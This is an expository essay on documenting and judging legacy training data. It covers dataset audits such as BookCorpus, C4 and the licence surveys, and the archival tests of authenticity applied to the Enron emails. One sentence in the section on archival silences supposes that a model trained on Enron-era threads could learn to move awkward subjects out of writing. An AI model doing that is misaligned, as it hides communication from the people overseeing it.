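A paper records what a dataset's makers meant to do, but inspecting the data can show that something else happened. BookCorpus was supposed to contain 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. The makers had set a minimum of 20,000 words per book, but 655 files were shorter. Bandy and Vincent also found 98 empty files and many others that appeared to have been cut off. The makers had also released all the sentences in two large files, which held over 170 million more words than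 the separate books, a difference Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain.

Sometimes a choice can be explained by looking at a tool that still exists. BookCorpus's makers wrote that they left out shorter books because those might be noisier. Bandy and Vincent suspect that the cut-off came from a button on Smashwords, the source of the books, that shows only those "Over 20K words". Other evidence is harder to interpret. BookCorpus has a folder of 600 vampire books, but neither of two later collections from Smashwords has any books in that category, presumably because the site had dropped or renamed it.

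BookCorpus was no longer public, and Bandy and Vincent were lucky to get the files at all, through a security hole in the makers' website. The totals match the published ones, so the copy is probably close to the original, but the two couldn't confirm that BERT was trained on it. Some files are empty, possibly because the makers deleted those books later.

In *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*, Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020) rewrote the datasheet for people who use machine translation data but did not make it. They removed the questions about who collected the data and when, because publishers rarely give this information. They also removed every question about preprocessing, because an outsider would most likely know nothing about it. They replaced these with questions a user can answer, such as where the user got this copy and whether a log of changes exists. The answers are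 a start on a custody history, the sequence of people and institutions that have held the records.

Facts about a group sometimes survive when facts about its individual members are lost. Gebru and colleagues give the example of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became a research dataset after it collapsed. Demographic information is available for its workforce as a whole but not for each employee. The buyer of a company archive could likewise look for staff surveys or annual reports that describe the workforce.

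People also had a purpose in creating legacy records, which a datasheet can miss because its first question is why someone made the *dataset*. Bandy and Vincent therefore added questions about who wrote the books and why. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) found that this history matters in the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for testing algorithms that classify measurements over time. In one case, researchers had recorded the airway pressure of pigs to see whether it could reveal bleeding, but the archive uses the recordings to test whether an algorithm can tell which pig is which. Swelam and colleagues consider the task artificial in 52 of the datasets, so a high score on those may be weak evidence of usefulness in a hospital or factory.

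### What outsiders recovered about C4

Outsiders learned more about how documents were selected for C4, a corpus of web text that Google made to train its T5 model. Google applied a published series of filters to an April 2019 snapshot of the web. The snapshot and the filters both survived, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, could rebuild the corpus with and without the filters. The filters reduced 1.1 billion English documents to 365 million.

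One filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, so the filter itself relied on reused legacy data. It removed about 30 million documents. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 of them by topic and found that only 31 per cent were in groups of largely sexual content. Other groups covered science, medicine and law.

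The filter removed 42 per cent of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English, against 6.2 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and will have mislabelled some web pages, but the gap is probably too large for those errors to explain all of it. Anyone could have read the filter's rule in 2019, but its effect became clear only when someone compared the text it removed with the text it kept. The buyer of a company archive seldom gets the removed text.

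Dodge and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence for dates and places. They dated pages to the day the Internet Archive first saved them, which put 92 per cent of a sample between 2011 and 2019. But the Archive had saved only about 65 per cent of C4's pages, sometimes months after they appeared. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of pages, though a writer may live far from the server. For many pages, they had no way to learn who the writer was.

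Software generated some of the text in C4. The largest single source was Google's patent site, and more than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Many of these were machine-translated, some from text that optical character recognition had extracted from scans.

### Audits of licences and sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has checked documentation on a much larger scale. Its first audit, in 2023, covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. On popular hosting sites, the group found more than 70 per cent of licences missing and reported error rates of more than 50 per cent.

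The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 datasets to their original sources, sometimes through a series of code repositories, websites and papers.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no documented licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Data whose licence conflicts with its sources' terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

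The second row measures text in tokens and the rest in hours. A conflict here means that the dataset has a permissive licence, or none, but at least one of its sources forbids commercial use. Some of these licences may not be "wrong", because Longpre and colleagues consider it an open question whether such terms are enforceable. The fall from over 70 to 19 per cent for text isn't clear evidence of progress, because the earlier figure describes what hosting sites displayed, while the later one describes what remained undocumented after auditors had searched three sites.

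Longpre and colleagues blame repackaging, because each time someone combines old datasets into a new one, they can attach a new licence and leave out the earlier documentation. Details of the conditions under which the data was collected can be lost in the same way, but the audits focus on permission and don't measure this.

In their results, the most common recorded source for datasets that AI models had helped to write was ChatGPT with no version given, at 15 per cent. Several models have been called ChatGPT. If models can pass on traits through the text they generate, as the subliminal learning experiments suggest, a developer would need to know which one was used.

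### How completely people fill in the forms

Popular datasets have much better documentation than obscure ones. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9 per cent had a non-empty description page, or card, but those datasets accounted for 95.0 per cent of downloads. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 per cent had some content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on biases and limitations made up just 2.1 per cent of the text.

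Even for popular datasets, download pages often omit how the data was collected. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites, in work that first appeared in 2023. About 95 per cent of the pages described tasks people had used the data for, but only 53 per cent explained how the makers had collected it, 19 per cent gave the collection period and 8 per cent described the people who collected it. None explained what happened to older versions.

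Arda and colleagues found a similar gap in papers that introduce datasets. They looked for the 30 Croissant fields in 602 of these papers and found that a paper covered 64 per cent of the fields on average. More than 90 per cent of the papers discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than 25 per cent gave the collection period. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted the answers. Reviewers checked its answers for only 102 of the papers and judged 83.4 per cent of those answers fully correct.

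Documentation for new datasets may improve because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made Croissant's Responsible AI fields compulsory for dataset papers in 2026. Such a requirement can't recover information that the makers of older datasets never recorded. All three studies also measured whether the documentation gave an answer, not whether the answer was true.

### Unknown, blank or not asked

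A missing answer on a dataset documentation form can mean that nobody knows the answer, that nobody looked for it, that the question doesn't apply, or that the form didn't include the question. The reader usually has to guess which.

Gebru and colleagues tell dataset makers to omit questions that don't apply, but they set no rule for questions that nobody can answer. Their own sample datasheets are inconsistent. The datasheet for a set of news photographs has "Unknown" for whether anyone had studied the dataset's effects on people. The one for film reviews has "N/A", although the question applied, because people wrote the reviews.

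Removing the hard questions makes missing information even harder to interpret. In the version by Costa-jussà and colleagues, writers may still add anything they know about preprocessing, but if they add nothing, a reader can't tell whether the makers didn't preprocess the data or the writer had no information. The BookCorpus datasheet has no entry for cost, probably for a simpler reason. The question appears in a January 2020 text of the form, but Bandy and Vincent may have worked from a version without it.

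Machine-readable formats have the same problem. In PROV, a statement can link an agent to an activity without giving a plan, which can mean either that there were no instructions or that nobody identified them. That difference could matter for old labels. Arda and colleagues mark a Croissant field as null when the paper doesn't supply the answer, even if the dataset's web page does. Rondina and colleagues score each item as present, absent or not applicable, so a dataset creator who searched and wrote "unknown" would presumably get the same score as one who wrote nothing.

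Bandy and Vincent come closest to separating these cases. They use "Unknown", "Likely no" and "No" as different answers, and mark the questions they added themselves. But the evidence for "Likely no" can be weak. They give that answer for ethics review because the original paper doesn't mention one, and authors sometimes leave out a review that took place.

How a study treats unknown answers can change its result. Swelam and colleagues checked whether the test data in each UCR dataset was independent of the training data, since an algorithm can score well by recognising a person or recording it has already seen. They found a problem in 41 of the 128 datasets, which they reported as a minimum because the documentation for 65 didn't identify the people or recording sessions well enough for a full check. If they had counted missing information as a pass, two-thirds of the archive would have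 appeared sound.

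## How do archivists judge whether an old record can be trusted?

Archivists can rarely question the people who made a record, so they judge it by other evidence, such as which organisation created it, what other records that organisation kept with it, who has held it since, and whether its form fits its supposed origin.

### Keeping records together

*Archival provenance* is the principle that people should understand a record through the person or organisation that created it and through that creator's other records. French and Dutch archivists developed it in the 19th century. Archivists keep together everything that one person or organisation made or received in the course of its work, whereas librarians shelve books by subject. Archivists call such a collection a *fonds*, and they call the rule against mixing different creators' records *respect des fonds*. In machine learning, provenance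 usually has the narrower meaning of the history of a single file or dataset.

The rule exists because a record loses evidence when someone takes it out of its series. Suppose a manager writes a memo about a faulty pump. If the memo is in the repair files, between an inspection report and an order for a new pump, its position suggests that someone acted on the warning. If it is in the manager's drafts, perhaps nobody else saw it. A researcher who moves the memo to a folder of pump memos from many companies preserves every word but destroys that evidence.

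Archivists also keep the *original order*, the arrangement the creator gave the records. The emails of Enron, the failed energy company, show why. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004), Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang found that the "Deleted Items" folder of Kenneth Lay, the company's chairman, held 1,124 almost identical messages demanding that he donate the proceeds of stock sales. Without the folder, a reader could not tell that Lay, or someone with access to his mailbox, had thrown the messages away.

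Archivists call the link between records from the same activity the *archival bond*. It begins when someone makes or receives a record and files it, according to *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) by InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records. The project found that many computer systems never captured this link.

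Archivists also consider who has held the records. If trustworthy institutions have held them without a break, outsiders have had little chance to alter them. But a gap in custody doesn't prove that anyone altered them.

*Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that computers make all these ideas harder to apply. For instance, a database may have no single original order because each user can sort the same records differently.

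### Authentic, reliable and accurate

Archivists judge whether a record is *authentic*, or genuine, mainly from how people have kept it and passed it on. They judge whether it is *reliable* as a statement of fact from how its creator made it, including whether its form is complete and how strictly the organisation controlled the procedure for making it. A record is *accurate* if its content is correct. Reliability doesn't guarantee this, and an unreliable record may still be correct, so archivists need to compare the content with something outside the record.

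Confusing authenticity with reliability can do great harm. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls recorded by Horizon, its accounting system. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. A printout could therefore be authentic, exactly as Horizon had produced it, and still report a loss that never happened. Proving that the printout was authentic would not have helped the accused, who needed evidence about how the system made its records.

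### Reading the form of a document

Diplomatics is the study of a document's form and of how people created it and passed it on. Jean Mabillon, a French monk, introduced it in 1681 to test whether charters were authentic, according to *Diplomatics and Archives*. Luciana Duranti, the archival scholar who directed InterPARES, adapted it for modern archivists in a series of articles beginning in 1989. Duranti explains in *Diplomatics* that the early scholars assumed that a document's form reveals its function, and that documents are similar enough for an examiner to compare each one with a single ideal form.

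Suppose a buyer of a closed company's files finds an email that approves a payment of $40,000. A diplomatic examination could start with the people involved. InterPARES distinguishes the author, who has the authority to issue a record, from the writer, who composes it, and the originator, whose address it comes from. If an assistant composed the email in the finance director's name and sent it from the assistant's own address, the director is the author and the assistant is both the writer and the originator. A model trained on the email would learn how the assistant writes, even though the email is in the director's name.

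The examiner next compares the email's form with that of other approvals from the same company and year. They may all have a reference number and a standard closing line. If this email has a type of reference number that the company adopted two years later, someone probably forged or edited it. An approval should also follow a request and lead to a payment, so the examiner looks for both elsewhere in the files. Finally, the examiner checks for signs that the record was completed. On a charter these might be a seal and the names of witnesses, and for an email they are the time of sending and the copy in the recipient's mailbox. Without them, the email may be a draft that never took effect.

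The kind of copy the examiner has also matters. A *copy in the form of an original* is identical to the original. An *imitative copy* reproduces the content and form, but a reader can tell it from the original. A *simple copy* reproduces only the content. Most text in a training set is probably a simple copy at best, because developers tend to strip out the formatting and headers that diplomatics relies on.

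A document in perfect form can still be untrue. Duranti separates juridical truth, which is what a document establishes under the law or an organisation's rules, from historical truth, which is what happened. Suppose a moderator deletes a post for rudeness but chooses "spam" from the menu because it is quicker. Diplomatics can confirm that the moderator officially deleted the post as spam, but it can't recover the real reason, which a developer would want a model to learn.

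### The InterPARES requirements

Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that a record is authentic if its creator relied on it in the ordinary course of business. InterPARES argued that electronic records need more evidence, because storing a file, retrieving it or moving it to new software can change it. An archivist has to establish the record's *identity*, meaning what distinguishes it from all other records, and its *integrity*, meaning that it is complete and uncorrupted in its essentials. An email can keep its integrity as plain text if the names, date and message survive, but a map loses its integrity if it loses its colours.

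InterPARES set out eight requirements for the period when the creator still holds the records. The archivist looks for evidence of the following:

1. **Record attributes.** Every record has certain facts attached to it. For identity, these are the people involved, the matter it concerns, its dates (of writing, sending, receipt and filing), its archival bond and any attachments. For integrity, they are the office that handled the record, the office responsible for the official copy, and any later notes or technical changes.
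2. **Access.** The creator controlled who could make, change, annotate, move or destroy records.
3. **Loss and corruption.** The creator had working procedures to prevent, discover and correct both, such as backups and a log of changes.
4. **Media and technology.** The creator protected the records as storage media decayed and software changed.
5. **Documentary forms.** The creator decided what form the records of each procedure should take.
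6. **Authentication.** If the law or the organisation required someone to certify records, there were rules about which records, who certified them and how.
7. **Authoritative record.** If a record existed in several copies, the creator had a way to identify the official one.
8. **Transfer of documentation.** When records left the live system, the creator had rules about which documentation went with them.

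Small omissions can make a record misleading. For example, if staff sent a message to a mailing list, the archive needs the list as it stood at the time, or a later reader will be wrong about who received the message.

The more requirements a creator meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. There is no minimum score. Most small startups would probably do badly, since few would have named an office to keep official copies, but their emails could still be genuine. When a creator does badly, the archivist can't presume that its records are authentic and has to verify them.

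To judge whether old records can be trusted, an archivist examines them and looks for outside evidence. InterPARES suggests comparing them with backup tapes or copies held elsewhere, checking them against a register of incoming and outgoing mail, and analysing the text or the storage medium. The archivist can also study logs of changes or ask a trusted third party to testify. The buyer of a startup's chat archive could try several of these methods, such as comparing a sample with copies that former staff still have.

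The standard is stricter once an archive holds the records. To vouch for its copies, the archive must meet all three requirements in a second set. It must keep unbroken custody under effective controls, and it must document each round of copying, including the date, the person responsible and any known loss. Its description of the fonds must also cover how the records have changed since they were created.

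### What an archive stores beside the file

The *Open Archival Information System* (OAIS) is a standard model for archives that preserve digital information over the long term. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which space agencies set up, wrote it, and ISO (2025), the international standards body, publishes the current edition. In the terms of the earlier edition from CCSDS (2012), an archive should store several kinds of information with each file, including:

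- *Provenance information*: where the content came from, how it has changed and who has held it.
- *Context information*: why someone created the content and how it relates to other content.
- *Fixity information*: how the archive makes sure that nobody alters the content without documenting the change.

The archive also keeps identifiers, access restrictions and *representation information*, which is whatever a future reader needs to make sense of the data. In the earlier ticket archive example, the lost table of numbered closing codes was representation information. Gathering such material when the data arrives usually takes less work than rediscovering it later.

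To check fixity, archives commonly use a *hash*, a string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Copies with different hashes are different, while copies with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But a hash can reveal only changes made after someone first calculated it. If a company deletes its customer complaints in March and a broker calculates the hash in April, every later copy can match that hash and still lack the complaints.

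### What a court infers from age

American courts accept age as evidence that a document is authentic. Under *Rule 901* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate an "ancient" document or data compilation by showing that its condition creates no suspicion, that it was where an authentic one would likely be, and that it is at least 20 years old. Judges formerly required 30 years, according to *§ 28.08 Ancient Documents*, a guide to the rule. The guide cites a 2006 case in which a historian who had worked extensively in the archives testified that documents from the Second World War raised no suspicion.

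Archivists can place some trust in an old document found where it belongs, because few people would forge one and plant it in the right file decades before anyone needed it. This reasoning works best for paper, where ink and wear are hard to fake. A computer file may look the same at any age, so trusting it depends more on knowing where it has been kept.

Until 2017, age could also help to get a document's content accepted as true. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, but Rule 803(16) made an exception for any authentic document at least 20 years old. In the terms used above, the exception treated authenticity as proof of reliability. In 2016, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules objected in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* that a document "does not magically become reliable" when it turns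 20.

The committee had tolerated this because lawyers seldom used the exception. The law professor Daniel Capra found fewer than 100 reported cases involving it since the rules took effect in 1975. But huge amounts of email and other electronic data were about to turn 20 years old, and parties could have used the exception to admit unreliable material. Reliable records would usually qualify under other exceptions, such as the one for business records.

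The committee first proposed to abolish the exception. Lawyers objected that they needed it for cases about slow-developing diseases, pollution and old insurance policies, where paper from decades ago may be the only evidence. The committee then limited it to documents prepared before 1 January 1998, a date it admitted was somewhat arbitrary. It considered keeping the exception for paper alone but decided that it couldn't draw a useful line, because people print electronic files and scan paper ones. The cutoff applies to the date when someone recorded the statement, so a later scan of a 1995 letter still qualifies, but a sentence added to the letter in 2005 doesn't. *Something Old and Something New* (Lampley, 2018) notes that the change took effect on 1 December 2017.

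The committee did not change the rule on authentication, so a court can still accept a 2001 email as genuine because of its age, but it cannot accept the email's contents as true for that reason. That seems a sensible default for old training data too.

### Testing the Enron emails

The Enron emails are a good test case because several parties handled them and left partial accounts of what they did. The emails are also part of The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

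The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) obtained the Enron emails while investigating whether Enron and other firms had manipulated energy prices in the western United States. It also searched memos, sales reports and recorded conversations, according to Hemminger's *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron* (2005). On 26 March 2003, FERC posted more than 1.6 million emails online, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013). Enron soon asked FERC to remove employees' personal details, and on 7 April FERC announced in the Federal Register (2003) that it would take the emails down temporarily.

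FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) reports that companies and individuals had asked for the removal of 124,697 different documents. Over three orders, FERC permanently withheld 29,085 (23 per cent) and cleared the other 95,612 for release. Its *Order on Rehearing* (2004), two months later, may have changed the totals. The last batch FERC withheld included home telephone numbers, personal photographs, spam and employee performance evaluations, so training data drawn from the remaining documents contains less about how Enron's managers judged their staff.

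Most researchers use a version of the Enron emails that comes from raw files Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought from a government contractor for $10,000. Researchers at SRI International, a non-profit institute, corrected what William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University calls "a number of integrity problems", and Cohen put the result online. The dataset was part of the CALO project, which was building a software assistant for office work. According to the project's *Enron Email Dataset* page, this version has no attachments, and some messages were deleted at the request of employees. Invalid addresses were also replaced with ones in a standard form. Cohen gets questions about the emails every week and can't answer them, mostly because they concern preparation work that he knows nothing about.

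According to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, the preparers also gave every message a new identifier, put the dates into a standard format and left out some headers. They corrected an error in FERC's data, where eight of the 158 mailbox owners were duplicates with misspelled names.

It is unclear how far CMU's deletions match FERC's. The earliest version Cohen lists dates from 2 March 2004, six days before FERC's third order, so it can't simply follow FERC's final decisions. Cohen has since asked users to replace that version and two later ones.

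The accounts also disagree about attachments. Ball (2025) writes in *Still on Dial-Up* that the emails FERC released had been stripped of all attachments, but EnronData's *FERC Enron Email Dataset* describes FERC's data as including them. EnronData is probably right, because it details the file format and reports that a researcher, Mark Dredze, copied attachment information from FERC's data into a version of CMU's data.

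Klimt and Yang cut the collection further, from 619,446 messages to 200,399. They removed folders that software had generated, such as "all_documents", which contained many duplicates. They explained this choice, which was reasonable because they wanted to study how people file their email. Someone counting how often staff repeated a phrase would get very different results from the two versions.

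FERC's own copy has changed hands as well. Aspen Systems maintained it during the investigation, and Lockheed Martin later hosted it. FERC told Emma Best, whose request appears in *Enron datasets*, that another contractor, CACI, hosted most of it. A guide from FERC (2020) lists nine databases. FERC also offers copies of Enron's trading databases, which hold about 2 terabytes, according to its *Enron's Energy Trading Business Process and Databases*.

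The table applies the tests to CMU's version.

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Respect des fonds | Partly met | All from one company, but only about 150 mailboxes, without the trading databases |
| Original order | Partly met | The folders survive, but some messages are gone |
| Custody history | Partly met | The main holders are on record, but much of what they did is not |
| Record attributes | Partly met | Names and dates survive in altered form; attachments are missing |
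| Enron's controls and forms (requirements 2 to 6) | Open | CMU's page doesn't cover them |
| Authoritative record | Open | Many messages had several copies, and CMU's page doesn't identify an official one |
| Documentation of transfer and copying | Not met | Cohen can't answer questions about preparation |
| Fixity | Open | CMU's page gives no hash |
| Ancient documents: authenticity | Probably met | Over 20 years old, with a well-known source, but with known alterations |
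| Ancient documents: hearsay exception | Not met | The emails date from 2000 to 2002 |

Despite the poor marks, the messages are very probably authentic. Enron had strong reason to disown embarrassing emails, but it asked FERC to protect the privacy of the employees in them, which makes sense only if the emails were real. Vincent Kaminski, Enron's former head of research, told MIT Technology Review he was disturbed to see private exchanges about job candidates made public. Testimony from people who would rather the emails had stayed secret is better evidence than most of the paperwork InterPARES asks for.

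A developer who doubts a particular message can look for it in FERC's databases. The developer can also check whether CMU's file has changed since January 2019 by comparing it with the one the Library of Congress downloaded that month for its *Enron email dataset* record.

Reliability is separate from authenticity and varies by message. For example, one practice Hemminger describes, called "Fat Boy", was scheduling false demand for electricity. Such a schedule would be an authentic Enron record but an unreliable one, because the demand it recorded didn't exist.

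The Pile keeps even less of the evidence. It reduces each email to its body, without the sender, date or folder, except where a reply quotes an earlier message with its headers. A developer with only that text can't apply most of these tests without first finding the same message in an older version.

### Society, custodians and silences

In recent decades, many archivists have come to see the creator as only part of a record's provenance. In 2006 Tom Nesmith gave the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Traditional archival provenance would tie it to Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith's broader view, which he called *societal provenance*, also included the Aboriginal communities that wrote on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors who helped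 turn it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

If provenance includes the society that produced a record, it has no obvious limit, and no developer could document the whole society behind an email archive. But this broader view includes people whom a list of creators and owners leaves out. For the Enron emails, they include the employees who asked for deletions, the FERC staff who ruled on those requests, and the researchers who prepared the data for testing office software. Each group influenced what a model can now learn from the emails.

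Archivists who take this view also study silences, meaning what people never wrote down or didn't keep. Verne Harris, writing about the archives of apartheid South Africa, described the surviving record as a sliver of what happened. Email archives have silences too. Kaminski recalled that the abbreviation "LTOL", for "let's take this offline", became popular after Enron's collapse, so a company archive from those years may show that a difficult conversation took place but not what anyone said. A model trained on many such threads could learn to move awkward subjects out of writing.

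Some gaps in a record are deliberate, and a developer shouldn't always try to fill them. EDRM, which sets standards for handling electronic evidence, withdrew two of its three versions of the Enron emails because they still contained personal information, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. A developer who found one of those versions would have a more complete record, but using it could expose people who had asked FERC to remove their messages.

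## What can archival practice add to dataset documentation?

Archivists could add a record of why people kept or discarded material and descriptions that explain the reasoning behind a guess, both of which most dataset forms lack. For several years, researchers have argued for borrowing from archives, and one group has scored machine learning datasets against archival ideas.

### Describing a dataset and describing records

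Suppose an online forum closes and a developer buys its moderation log, which lists every post that moderators reviewed and whether they removed it. Someone filling in a datasheet would describe the log itself, while an archivist would describe it as one series among the forum's records, alongside the rule book, the training slides and the appeals. If managers reversed a third of one month's removals, the appeals would show it, but someone with only the log would not know about the reversals.

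Jo and Gebru (2020) point out in *Lessons from Archives* that the US census form offered three codes for race in 1860 and eight categories in 1890. Someone coded as mixed race in 1860 could have fallen under any of three categories in 1890, so anyone who combines the two censuses needs the forms as well as the answers. An archivist who follows respect des fonds would keep the forms and answers together.

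The makers of a dataset should ideally write its datasheet while they build it, but an archivist usually starts describing records after their creator has finished with them, sometimes decades later. The archivist also expects later archivists to revise the description.

A dataset's makers know the most about it, but they also want people to use it. An archivist has less reason to make the records look better than they are and, in many places, belongs to a professional body that can expel members for breaking its code of conduct. However, an archivist has to infer from the records what the makers could have remembered.

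Archivists also record the reasoning behind uncertain claims. An archivist might write that a forum's moderators probably got a new rule book in spring 2014, because they first cite "rule 7b" in March and the copy in the training folder is dated April. Anyone who later finds the original announcement can see which part of the reasoning to correct. When a form has a field for the rule book's date, the writer either fills it in or leaves it blank. A datasheet has room for the reasoning too, but nothing in the form prompts the writer to include it.

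### Jo and Gebru's lessons

Eun Seo Jo of Stanford University and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Google and had led the work on datasheets, called for a specialism in data collection within machine learning. They contrasted "laissez-faire" collection, such as downloading whatever is on the web, with the "interventionist" approach of archivists, who decide what belongs in a collection. The table lists their five themes, the parallels they drew and some of their proposals.

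| Theme | Archives | Nearest parallel in AI | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Mission statements and collection policies | Model objectives and users' needs | Publish a mission statement with each dataset and accept additions that fit it |
| Consent | Archives run by the communities they document | Crowdsourcing | Let contributors describe material in their own words and limit access to it |
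| Power | Consortia that share costs and holdings | Data trusts | Form consortia so that small institutions can afford careful collection |
| Transparency | Appraisal guidelines and records | Datasheets | Record what people added or removed, and have several people review it |
| Ethics and privacy | Codes of conduct | AI codes of ethics | Make data collection a full-time profession with enforceable standards |

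The transparency proposal is the most useful for legacy records. *Appraisal* is an archivist's decision about whether material is worth keeping. Jo and Gebru interviewed staff at the Hoover Archives in California, who work in four stages. A mission statement defines the subject, and a collection policy sets out what to look for and where. Archivists then judge whether a group of records fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it may have later. Finally, they index the material and may discard items that are private or irrelevant. Committees handle the first two stages, and professional staff handle the other two.

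Archivists record their decisions. A datasheet for the moderation log could note that someone removed 40,000 entries. An appraisal record would also give the reason, who decided and what policy they were following. If the reason was "duplicates", a developer can probably ignore the removal, but if it was "decisions later overturned", the log will make the moderators look more consistent than they were.

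Jo and Gebru tried their ideas on WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI collected to train its GPT-2 model. OpenAI took pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. It excluded Wikipedia and blocked some sections of Reddit for offensive content. It did not disclose whether it had otherwise selected particular sections, or when it had collected the links. Jo and Gebru drafted the mission statement they thought WebText should have had, and another for a companion collection of English from Americans who seldom write online.

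They had to infer some of OpenAI's motives, such as saving time and money, which also shows how hard this is for outsiders. A mission statement is good evidence of purpose if the collectors wrote it before they began. The files of a company that has closed won't have one, because the staff weren't building a collection. The buyer can still record why it wanted the files and what it left out.

Jo and Gebru admit several limits. Machine learning datasets are much larger than most archives, and full-time staff, documentation and planned collecting all cost money. Many developers have commercial reasons to keep data secret, while archives exist to preserve it. Selective collecting also gives curators a lot of power and exposes them to political pressure. They answer that having several layers of reviewers spreads that power more widely than leaving the choices to one engineer.

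### Maemura's critique

Emily Maemura, who studies data practices at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argues that any lessons from archives should start with archival provenance, which Jo and Gebru barely discuss. Her case study examines how members of the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits dataset licences, write about the origins of data.

Maemura found that they treat authenticity as something to trace and verify, with tools such as digital watermarks, as if the data were scientific measurements. They treat creators mainly as copyright holders and look for a single creator to credit or pay. They hardly mention the people who label data. Maemura also sees a tension between the scientific and legal views. US copyright law doesn't protect facts, so the more a dataset looks like a set of facts, the weaker its compilers' claim to own it.

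One of the three lessons she draws is that evidence is always partial and political. She extends the ideas of societal provenance and archival silences to datasets, where technical choices, such as a filter for toxic language, also affect what survives. This is a good reason to describe who is missing from a dataset and why. It is less helpful to a developer who needs to know whether someone forged a particular email, which still requires the older archival tests.

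Developers can also learn from archival practice that they have obligations to people other than the rights holder. Maemura draws on the archivists Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor, who argued in 2016 that archivists are responsible to a record's creator, the people it describes, those who use it and the wider community. In the forum example, the company's signature establishes only that the developer has the owner's permission. The developer also has obligations to the moderators, whose judgement the model will learn from, and to the many people in the log who never expected anyone to keep their posts.

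She also argues that no documentation standard can settle provenance. She thinks documentation should guide a reader's interpretation and stay open to revision, and that developers need trained "data archivists" to write it. She thinks standards achieve little unless someone pays for this work.

The critique rests on a close reading of one project. The Initiative set out to audit licences, so its members' focus on rights is unsurprising. Data statements and CrowdWorkSheets already cover the people who label data, so the critique applies better to licence audits than to AI documentation as a whole.

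### The case for standard fields

A developer who combines thousands of datasets can't read a prose description of each one. If the same information is in standard fields, a program can find every label set that has no recorded instructions, or every collection that ends before 2015.

Some researchers want more standardisation. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a scoring system covering ten aspects of data quality, including the source, the annotation methods and the documentation. It scores 100 NeurIPS dataset submissions by hand and uses language models to score papers from other conferences. It suggests that weak datasets may get through review because conferences have no measurable criteria. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* also calls for standard infrastructure. It found that a dataset's origin is often unclear because its makers describe their filtering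 ambiguously, and that only a few hosting sites offer structured metadata and version control.

Standard formats can spread quickly. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), 426 of the 497 papers (86 per cent) in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track had a Croissant file that a program could retrieve. All but 2 of the 425 papers that gave a public address for their data had one, compared with only 3 of the 72 that gave no address. But hosting sites can generate the basic fields automatically, so the existence of a file is weak evidence that anyone explained how the data was collected.

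Maemura seems right that a metadata field is a poor place for an argument, but archivists also use standards heavily. Jo and Gebru list three kinds, which govern what a description contains, how it is structured and which terms it uses. A record of the forum's rule book could have "2014" in a date field, where a program can find it, and the reasoning for that date in a note beside it. Maemura doesn't oppose standards as such, so the disagreement may be about which work to fund. Once a format exists, applying it to each dataset takes little work, while every note needs someone to investigate.

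### Documenting what AI tools do to records

Archivists have also begun to document their own use of AI. InterPARES Trust AI, the fifth phase of the InterPARES project, runs from 2021 to 2026 and studies how AI can help keep public records available and trustworthy (Duranti, 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*). One of its main ideas is *paradata*, which *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) defines as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process records, and about the people who carried out those procedures.

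The term "paradata" comes from survey research. In the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper realised that the keystrokes and cursor movements logged by survey software could help researchers evaluate a questionnaire. People who build digital reconstructions of historic sites later adopted the word for a record of their decisions. Under their London Charter, they should make clear whether a reconstruction follows evidence or is hypothetical. That would be a good rule for anyone who restores missing dates or labels in old data.

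Cameron and colleagues were writing for archivists, but AI developers now do similar things. A developer might use a language model to remove names from the forum's posts or to discard low-quality threads. Paradata for that step would include the model's version, its instructions, the reason for using it and the person who approved the result. Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, likewise want archivists to document who used an AI tool, how and why.

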